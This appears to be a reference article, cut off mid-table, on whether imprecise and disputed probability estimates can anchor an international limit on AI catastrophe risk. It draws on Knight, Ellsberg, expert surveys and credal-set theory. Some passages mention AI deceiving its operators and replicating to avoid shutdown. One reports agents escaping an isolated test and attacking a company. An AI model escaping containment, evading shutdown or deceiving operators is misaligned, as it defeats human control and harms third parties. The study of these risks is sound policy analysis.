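# Imprecise and deeply uncertain probabilities as inputs to an AI catastrophe risk target

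## A limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the kinds of uncertainty it meets

A probability limit is a ceiling that the parties to an agreement place on the chance of a defined event over a stated period. Aviation and nuclear regulators already use such limits. For artificial intelligence, the event would be a catastrophe that advanced AI systems cause, for instance by escaping human control, and the parties would be states, because the harm might spread beyond the country that built the system. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with four older safety-critical industries and say that risk assessments should consider both advanced AI's potential for large, irreversible and poorly predictable harm and the possibility that its effects could cross borders.

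Applying a limit requires a probability to compare with it. Informed people give estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that differ by factors of a thousand or more, and some decline to give a number. This leaves open whether states could still make a commitment that other states can check.

### The form of the limit

Write C for the defined catastrophe, T for the period and B for the highest probability the parties will accept. The limit is then

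P(C happens within T) ≤ B.

How strict the limit is depends on the period T. A limit of 1 in 1,000 over ten years corresponds to a steady chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the parties renewed it every decade for a century, and the true chance equalled the limit each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 in 100. The formula also leaves out the evidence and the assumptions about developers' conduct on which the probability depends. The chance of catastrophe if every developer keeps its present safeguards may be far lower than the chance once one allows that some of them won't.

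Older industries set precise limits. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of an expert discussion held with the UK AI Security Institute, cites the US aviation rule that the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Behrens and Özcan report that US reactor operators must show a risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The British regulator relies less on numbers and mostly asks operators to show that they have cut risk as far as is economically and technically feasible. For AI, Behrens and Özcan found mainly voluntary schemes, in which a developer watches for a loosely defined condition and may then take a loosely defined action.

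Those rules use flight-hours and reactor-years, which accumulate in large numbers, whereas a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next decade covers a single period. Participants in the OECD discussion raised a similar worry that frontier systems are new, keep changing, and have little record of past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair reply about novelty, but a weaker one to the participants' other point, that frontier systems are general-purpose, so nobody has a full list of the uses that might lead to harm.

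The diplomatic model for such a limit is pledge-and-review, in which each state sets its own pledge, all report in a common form, and the parties periodically review the results. The best-known case is the *Paris Agreement*, a 2015 treaty under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC). Its parties share a goal of holding warming well below 2 °C and trying to limit it to 1.5 °C, but no state is individually bound to achieve a particular temperature. Each submits a national contribution every five years, and each new contribution should go beyond the last. States report their emissions using methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has accepted, and technical experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress.

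The collective limit gives that stocktake a standard for judging whether the pledges are enough. AI pledges would come in different units, since one government might promise to license large training runs and another to test models before release. Without a shared limit, reviewers could find that every promise had been kept and still not know whether the promises were enough. If the parties divided the limit into shares, it would become a budget.

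The analogy with warming is weak in one respect, because scientists can measure temperature and states can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, but no instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the true probability over ten years were 1 in 10, a hundred times the limit of 1 in 1,000. There would still be a 90% chance that the decade passed without a catastrophe, and the parties would then see what they would have seen if they had kept to the limit. So they have to rely on an estimate to judge whether they are within the limit, and estimates can be uncertain in different ways.

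### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Chance variation lies in the events themselves. The probability that the next throw of a fair die shows a six is 1 in 6, and studying the die further will not improve on that figure. A probability limit handles this kind of uncertainty easily.

Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. If someone throws a die and covers it with a cup, the result is already fixed. A person who has not looked may still give each number a probability of 1 in 6, but looking would remove the uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty about AI is probably epistemic. For example, whether a model that finished training last month would deceive its operators in some unusual situation is, at least in large part, a fact about that model that nobody has discovered yet.

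The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction, which much of the field still uses. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) kept the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer with records on thousands of similar houses is in that position. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is nearly unique. By this criterion, the chance of an AI catastrophe is an uncertainty.

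Knight argued that when a person faces a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person expresses an opinion as "so many successes in so many trials" and feels towards it as towards any other probability. Knight doubted that a sensible person would treat many decisions as wholly isolated, and the one exception he allowed was a decision with a whole fortune, or a life, at stake. A decision that risks catastrophe is about as close to that exception as a state can get. If Knight was right about how people act, a lack of statistics would not stop a government from acting on its best estimate as it would on any other probability.

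### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gave a reason to doubt this in 1961. It describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the reader chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet (payoff in dollars) | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
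|---|---|---|---|
| I: on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II: on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III: on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV: on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very commonly prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Each choice looks reasonable, because it takes a known chance over an unknown one. Bet I offers a 1 in 3 chance, while the chance in bet II could be anything from 0 to 2 in 3. Bet IV offers a 2 in 3 chance, while the chance in bet III could be anything from 1 in 3 to certainty.

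No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Suppose the person does have probabilities for the three colours, and prefers whichever bet is likelier to pay. Choosing I over II means

p(red) > p(black).

Choosing IV over III means

p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow).

Subtracting p(yellow) from both sides gives p(black) > p(red), which contradicts the first line. The sizes of the prizes don't matter, as long as the person prefers the larger one.

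The example challenged the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that anyone whose choices obey them acts as if holding a definite probability for every event. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two bets not depend on an outcome for which both pay the same. Yellow pays 0 under both I and II, and 100 under both III and IV, so a person who prefers I to II ought to prefer III to IV.

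Some people who choose the common pattern would call it a mistake and correct it if someone pointed it out. Ellsberg lists the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu among those who obeyed the axioms, or said they would. But a number of others, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, thought it over and kept their choices. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to people, many of them leading theorists, and ran no controlled experiment, so his report can't establish how common the pattern is in general. It does support the narrower claim that thoughtful people who understand the case for having a single probability sometimes decline, on reflection, to act as if they had one. Knight had discussed a similar urn and concluded that a person ignorant of the proportions would have to bet as though the chances were equal, but many of Ellsberg's respondents did not feel obliged to do so.

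Ellsberg called what troubled them ambiguity, which he described as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". A decision-maker faces ambiguity when that information is not enough to determine a single probability for an outcome that matters to the choice. This is well short of total ignorance, because the person can still rule out many probabilities. In the urn, p(red) is exactly 1/3, and p(black) can be any number λ from 0 to 2/3, which leaves 2/3 − λ for yellow. In a related version with two urns, letting people see a small, evenly split sample from the unknown urn only somewhat reduced their reluctance to bet on it.

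Ambiguity can also be high when information is plentiful but conflicting. Ellsberg suggested looking for it where evidence is scanty, unreliable or contradictory, where people's expectations differ widely, or where they express little confidence in their estimates. His examples included the results of research and development. The probability of an AI catastrophe seems to show all the signs he listed.

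According to Ellsberg's abstract for the RAND Corporation, many people in this state lean towards caution. They don't expect the worst, but they act as though it were somewhat more likely than they estimate. A government that behaves this way has two probabilities, the one it believes and the more cautious one it acts on. If a treaty requires governments to report only "the probability", it is unclear which one they should report.

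### Deep uncertainty, disagreement and vagueness

Deep uncertainty covers more than the urn example can represent. Everyone who looks at the urn agrees that it holds balls of three colours and agrees on what a win is worth. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. For example, when a town plans a sea wall for the year 2100, its engineers may disagree about how the ice sheets will break up, and its residents may disagree about what the marsh behind the wall is worth.

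Expert disagreement involves several people, whereas one person alone can face ambiguity. Two doctors may read the same chart and each be quite sure of their estimate, though one gives the patient a 20 per cent chance of recovery and the other gives 70. If the patient has to choose a treatment and has no reason to trust one doctor over the other, the patient faces ambiguity even though neither doctor does.

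Vagueness concerns what counts as the event. The OECD summary opens with the question of how many hot days make a heatwave. Two forecasters with identical weather models can report different chances of a heatwave if they define it differently. Similarly, two estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe may differ partly because people are picturing different events. A shared definition would remove that part of the difference, but more evidence would not. From here on, we assume the parties share a definition.

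### Three assessors and a test

Take B to be 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Three equally qualified assessors study the same evidence about the same defined catastrophe. One puts its probability at 1 in 100,000, another at 1 in 1,000, and the last at 1 in 10. (The figures are invented, and evenly spaced by factors of a hundred to keep the arithmetic easy.)

The lowest estimate is a hundredth of the limit, the middle one equals the limit, and the highest is a hundred times the limit. A government that wants its developers to carry on can quote the lowest figure, and a neighbour that wants them to stop can quote the highest, without either misrepresenting an expert. Anyone who must act on the assessors' reports faces ambiguity, because the assessors disagree and their equal qualifications give no reason to choose one over another. If they also used different models of how a catastrophe would come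 about, and nobody can say which model is right, the uncertainty is deep too.

What would help is a reviewable commitment, meaning a pledge that other parties can find kept or broken, by an agreed method, before the catastrophe that the pledge should prevent. The test for one is this reference's own. It has five parts:

1. The agreement defines the quantity that each party reports.
2. The parties fix the method for producing and judging that quantity before anyone knows the result.
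3. Competent reviewers who apply the method to the same evidence reach the same verdict.
4. "Broken" is a possible verdict, and reviewers can reach it while there is still time to act.
5. A party cannot pass merely by changing its assumptions.

Participants in the OECD discussion came close to parts of this test when they noted that thresholds are useful when people can assess against them, and the summary lists how to reduce "gameability" among its open questions. The fifth part of the test concerns gaming. A commitment fails it if a government can comply by replacing the assessor who puts the probability at 1 in 10 with the one who puts it at 1 in 100,000, even though no laboratory has changed anything. The test deliberately leaves out punishment. The compliance committee under the UNFCCC treaty must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and states can still learn from the reports and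 reviews whether another state is doing what it pledged.

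## How far apart the estimates lie, and why they stay apart

Real experts disagree nearly as widely as the three invented assessors. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* describes a chart of expert forecasts from 2022 in which the chance of human extinction by 2100 ranges from 0.1% to 100%, with the answers spread fairly evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. A shared definition and period would remove some of this disagreement, so treaty drafters need to know how much would remain.

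### What surveys and panels have found

The largest set of estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of those replies. When asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, respondents gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%.

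*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers for the same series in October 2023. The median then was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled in little more than a year while the mean hardly changed, so the trend in a treaty's risk estimate would have depended heavily on which of the two it used. AI Impacts thinks the newest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

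The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks about an event closer to one a treaty might define. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel asked between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. FRI also asked the experts to assume either slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by then. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives the medians without either assumption.

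| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the limit is again 1 in 1,000 over ten years, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk before 2031 already reaches it. The experts' median is three times the limit, or ten times if progress is rapid.

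Medians also hide the disagreement within each group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022 (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the spread of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their site AI as Normal Technology. The AI experts' median was 3%, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1% and a lower quartile too close to zero to read off the graph.

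Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Relying on one trusted expert instead of a panel would therefore still leave a wide range.

Public statements are harder to compare because speakers choose their own events and periods. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives this figure alongside about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no period stated. It also gives a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if nobody regulates or coordinates a slowdown. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton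 called 10% within a decade not unreasonable, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that in a Svenska Dagbladet poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors said 60 to 80% before 2050, others thought the risk low, and another group said too little is known for an estimate.

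### An attempt to argue the gap away

FRI tested whether longer and better-organised argument would bring estimates closer together. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All of them estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

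In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's final figure was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' estimate comes to about 0.016% a decade, well under the 1 in 1,000 limit, and the concerned group's comes to nearly 3%, almost thirty times the limit. Competent people with the same evidence would thus have reached opposite conclusions about whether the limit was met.

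FRI recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap says little about the field as a whole. The lack of movement is more telling. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it, since FRI found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. (One reader of the summary objected that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's leading point, that survival requires many things to go right.)

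The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would shift people's estimates for 2100. Call such a question Q and the catastrophe C. Anyone with consistent beliefs must have

P(C) = P(C | Q is true) × P(Q is true) + P(C | Q is false) × P(Q is false).

If both sides agree on how likely Q is, learning the answer cannot be expected to narrow the gap between them, because each side's estimate already averages over the two possible answers. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the sides also disagree about the near future. One of the best cruxes the participants found would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Most of the dispute concerned things that nobody would observe by 2030.

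A strong crux for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally wanted such a demonstration before they would revise their estimates. They may have had one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. FRI's newest panel had answered a few weeks earlier, so its figures can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

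### Where the width comes from

Statisticians call an insurer's records of similar cases a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different one might change an estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents as reference classes. In FRI's collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both observations are true, but neither set of cases includes anything like the loss of control over a machine.

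Without past cases, people reason through a model of how the catastrophe would happen, and they disagree about the model. FRI traced the gap to different expectations about four things: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for such a system, and how well society will respond. If an estimate is the product of four probabilities, two people who differ by a factor of four on each, in the same direction, will end up 256 times apart. The sceptics, unlike the concerned group, also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

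Part of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups in the collaboration thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). But the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of very bad outcomes, their estimates were 30% and 40%. A shorter treaty period may not reduce disagreement in relative terms. In FRI's 2026 medians, the experts' figures for rapid and slow progress differ by a factor of five for 2100 and by a factor of twelve for 2030.

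Changes in question wording have had uneven effects. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the four versions of its extinction question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and the fourth gave 10%. Yet in its newest survey, the researchers' median dates were 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. When another team asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. That is compatible with the other surveys, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something nearer.

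Unstated policy assumptions may matter more to a treaty than wording does. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some low forecasts must already allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. A government that quoted such a forecast to show that a treaty was unnecessary would be counting the effect of restrictions it was declining to adopt.

People also judge very small probabilities badly, and the error is hard to detect from a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both always know the true probability. G never gives a forecast below a floor ε of 1%, so their forecasts differ only when the true probability is below ε. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F's average advantage is of the order of ε² under a logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which squares the errors. Chance variation in the scores is far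 larger, so it would take about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic rule, or about 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that F outscores G.

Those totals apply when F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, most of the chance variation cancels, and a rough calculation gives a total of about 100,000 under either rule. That is still a very long record, and here the difference between 1% and 0.01% determines whether a country is within the limit.

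### Whether such estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these probabilities are too unreliable for governments to use. They argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability has to be able to justify it. The justification could come from past cases or a dependable theory. For asteroids, physics and thousands of small impacts let scientists work out the rate of large ones. Without past cases or a theory, the government could rely on a forecaster's record. For extinction from AI, they find no past cases, no theory and, for the reason just given, no record that would expose someone who inflates tiny risks.

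Averaging many forecasts would not help if the forecasters share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect an upward one. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting. Allowing for the chance that one's own model is wrong only adds another guess. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They accept that the evidence could improve and do not object to forecasts of nearer milestones. After Hubinger's statement, Shendruk (2026) renewed the complaint, in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, that no data support the numbers.

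The first reader to comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restrictions. The essay asserts that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The commenter agreed that policies should do well if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do well if it is high.

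Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That principle is reasonable for a government dealing with its own citizens, but it concerns liberty and doesn't make the risk any smaller. It also carries less weight between states, because a government that lets its developers go ahead exposes people in other countries who had no say. So the reply seems right to say that unreliability alone supports neither restriction nor inaction. The critique is still a problem for a probability limit, because if no government can justify its estimate to a sceptical neighbour, the two will have trouble agreeing on whether either has kept to the limit.

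### Models of misuse and estimates of extinction

Some researchers are trying to supply the missing models, mostly for deliberate misuse. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop with 22 experts and describe how one such method works. The modellers choose a scenario, such as a certain kind of criminal attacking a certain kind of target. They estimate how often attempts begin, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In its simplest form,

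expected damage per year = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success.

The starting values come from past attacks. Experts then use AI systems' scores on relevant tests to judge how much AI raises each value. A computer draws values from the resulting ranges many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

The misuse model starts with attacks that have happened and adds an estimate of what AI changes, but a forecaster who says "5% by 2100" can't start that way because nobody has a baseline rate for extinction. The misuse model also yields damage per year, and a reviewer who disputes the result can find the step responsible. In cybersecurity, modellers share a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. They write that, for catastrophic risks more generally, experts contest both the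 structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. This is deep uncertainty as defined earlier, and most analysts deal with it by describing several scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

Most of the misuse models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time, but if they always succeed or fail together, it succeeds half the time. Accounting for such dependence in a model with ten parameters would require estimating 45 pairwise correlations.

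Because experts are scarce and expensive, some modellers have tried using language models instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which describes putting AI Impacts' question to 241 models, shows how definite the results can look. But Jackson and colleagues warn that such answers reflect the models' training data, and that asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular.

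Checking any of these models against outcomes is also difficult. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but AI catastrophes of the kind being modeled have not happened, and the work aims to prevent them. Workshop participants proposed partial checks, such as testing whether changing an uncertain input greatly changes the result, and comparing several models built on different assumptions. They also noted that any model covers only some of the ways harm could occur, so many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. A sound lower bound above the limit would show that the risk exceeds it, but one below the limit would leave open whether the risks left out of the model push the total above it.

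## Sets of probabilities in place of a single number

A lower bound on a probability excludes some values without choosing among the rest. The theory of imprecise probability extends this idea to whole probability functions, each of which assigns consistent probabilities to all the events in question. A person's credal set contains every probability function that the evidence leaves open. If only one function is left, ordinary probability theory applies.

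### Lower and upper probability

Let K be the credal set and C the catastrophe. The lower probability L(C) is the smallest probability that any member of K gives to C, and the upper probability U(C) is the largest:

L(C) = min { p(C) : p in K }

U(C) = max { p(C) : p in K }

Strictly, these are the infimum and supremum, because the values in an infinite set can approach a bound without reaching it. The three invented assessors put the probability at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. If K consists of their three functions, L(C) is 0.00001 and U(C) is 0.1.

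Each member of K is an ordinary probability function, so p(C) = 1 − p(not C). The member that gives C its largest probability must therefore be the one that gives "not C" its smallest, and so

U(C) = 1 − L(not C).

In the example, the assessors' probabilities of avoiding a catastrophe over the decade are 0.99999, 0.999 and 0.9. The smallest, 0.9, is the lower probability of avoiding one, so the upper probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Promising to keep the upper probability of catastrophe at or below 1 in 1,000 therefore means promising to keep the lower probability of avoiding one at or above 0.999.

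### Prices or beliefs

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the term "imprecise probability", interpreted the two numbers as prices. For a ticket that pays $100,000 if C happens and nothing otherwise, the lower probability sets the highest price at which a person would buy, and the upper probability sets the lowest price at which they would sell. Someone who adopted the assessors' range would buy the ticket for at most $1, sell it for at least $10,000, and do neither at prices in between.

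Bruno de Finetti, who had justified ordinary probability through betting, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it, which makes a person's highest buying price equal to their lowest selling price. Walley dropped this assumption and kept weaker requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* sets out. For instance, a person should reject a deal that is certain to lose, and should accept two deals together if each is acceptable alone. Buying prices for all possible deals meet these requirements exactly when they are the lowest expected values given by some set of probability functions. Walley can therefore derive credal sets from behaviour alone.

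The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce treat the set as a state of belief. Levi wrote that a person may decline to give a number because of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant one. Joyce compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion that fits the evidence. He credits the image to Adam Elga, who became the best-known critic of the approach. Levi also wanted the set to include every weighted average of its members, because a person undecided between two opinions should not rule out a compromise. In the three-assessor case, the set would then include every probability from 0.00001 to 0.1, with the same endpoints as before.

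Under Walley's reading, reviewers could in principle infer a government's lower and upper probabilities from the deals it would make. But bets on catastrophe would reveal these probabilities poorly, because the winner may not survive to be paid. Under Levi's and Joyce's reading, reviewers would have to rely on what the government reports.

### Why the interval is not enough

If a government reports only the two end points, readers may not be able to tell whether a safeguard helps. Suppose all three assessors think a proposed safeguard would halve the probability of catastrophe. The range is 0.00001 to 0.1 without the safeguard and 0.000005 to 0.05 with it, but these ranges are also compatible with a rise from 0.00001 to 0.05. Someone who has the credal set can compare each assessor's two figures and see that the probability falls by half in every case.

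Ellsberg's urn shows the same loss. Black and yellow each have an upper probability of 2/3, but the probability of drawing one or the other is also exactly 2/3, because more balls of one colour means fewer of the other, which the two intervals alone do not show.

Different sets can also have the same end points. One forecaster may think the probability is either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000, depending on which of two theories is right, while another can't exclude anything in between. Both would report the same interval. Even the full set does not show how many people hold each view or how strongly the evidence favours it.

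### Weights, confidence levels and the IPCC's scales

A second-order probability is a probability distribution over the members of the set. It gives each member a weight for how likely it is to be the right one. With a weight of one third on each assessor, the average is

(0.00001 + 0.001 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.034.

Nearly all of this comes from the highest estimate, so the answer depends heavily on that estimate's weight. The assessors are equally qualified, so nobody has a reason to prefer one of them. But equal weights would require a reason to think all three are equally likely to be right, which their equal qualifications don't provide.

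Another approach uses nested sets of probability functions and attaches a level of confidence to each set. Smaller sets get lower confidence because the right function could easily lie outside them. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed an early related approach in 1982, in which each probability function has a degree of reliability and the decision-maker ignores any function below a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts their example of three tennis matches. A bettor knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, has never heard of either player in the second, and has heard that one player in the third is far better, but not which. A 50% chance for each player seems right in all three, but 50% is much more reliable than other figures only in the first match. In the third, the most reliable figures are near 0 and 100%.

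In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill proposed that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence it requires, and so the larger the set of probabilities the decision-maker should consult. The philosopher Richard Bradley has defended a similar view. For an AI catastrophe, the decision-maker would usually consult the largest set. Someone could apply the method to the three assessors by attaching low confidence to exactly 0.001, medium confidence to 0.0001 to 0.01, and high confidence to 0.00001 to 0.1. But this treats the middle estimate as the most plausible, and the assessors' equal standing gives no reason to do so. If all three estimates are equally reliable, they enter at the same level and only the original credal set remains. Lyon (2017) suggests the more modest step of adding a best guess to each person's range, and presents evidence that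 this can make combined estimates more accurate.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates findings on two separate scales. Each term on the likelihood scale stands for a range of probabilities, so "very unlikely" means 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Confidence in the three assessors' estimates would be low, and "very unlikely" is the narrowest likelihood term that covers them all. IPCC authors might well omit that term, since the panel's guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings with at least high confidence.

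The likelihood scale is also too coarse for the limit. A probability of 1 in 1,000 falls inside the lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely". Experts could agree with very high confidence that a catastrophe belonged in that category, and the parties still wouldn't know whether they were within the limit.

| Representation | The three-assessor case | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set | Probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1; lower 0.00001, upper 0.1 | A decision on whose views count |
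| Distribution over probabilities | One third on each estimate; average about 0.034 | Exact weights |
| Nested sets | Low confidence in 0.001, medium in 0.0001 to 0.01, high in 0.00001 to 0.1 | An order of plausibility |
| IPCC scales | Low confidence; "very unlikely", or no likelihood term | A judgement of evidence and agreement |

### Evidence too thin to fix a number

Elga (2010) argues against imprecise probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives one of the clearest examples in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There are no relevant statistics and no obvious symmetry for estimating the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary. Greater intelligence or a faster computer would not help, because the problem is the evidence. Joyce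 concludes that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

A single number can also hide how much evidence lies behind it. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, 0.5 is a sensible probability for heads on the next toss. Symmetry also suggests 0.5 for a coin that nobody has tossed and whose bias nobody knows. A credal set can separate the two cases, with 0.5 alone for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. But the width of the range is not a reliable measure of the amount of evidence, because conflicting evidence can also make the range wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails. A government that saw a wide range from the assessors therefore could not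 conclude from it that nobody had studied the question.

When an ignorant person spreads probability evenly over the possibilities, the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose all anyone knows about some kind of AI accident is that the average wait for one is between 1 and 1,000 years. Spreading probability evenly over the wait gives about a 10% chance that it is under 100 years. The same knowledge can be expressed as a rate of between 0.001 and 1 accidents a year. Spreading probability evenly over the rate gives about a 99% chance that it is above 0.01 a year, which is equivalent to a wait of under 100 years. Climate modellers face this problem in practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because the time that ice stays in a cloud and the speed at which it falls are inversely related.

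Imprecision can arise even when every starting figure is exact. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two safeguards both fail. Each has a known probability of failure, x and y, but nobody knows how the failures are related. Then

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ p(both fail) ≤ min(x, y).

If each of the two safeguards fails with probability 0.01, the probability that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.01. If they fail independently, it is 0.0001, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit. If they always fail together, it is 0.01, ten times the limit. Choosing an exact figure requires an assumption about how the failures are related that the evidence does not support.

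### Elga's two bets

Elga accepts that imprecision is natural in such cases but argues that it is never perfectly rational. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as the claim that it will rain tomorrow.

| Choice | Result if H is true | Result if H is false |
|---|---|---|
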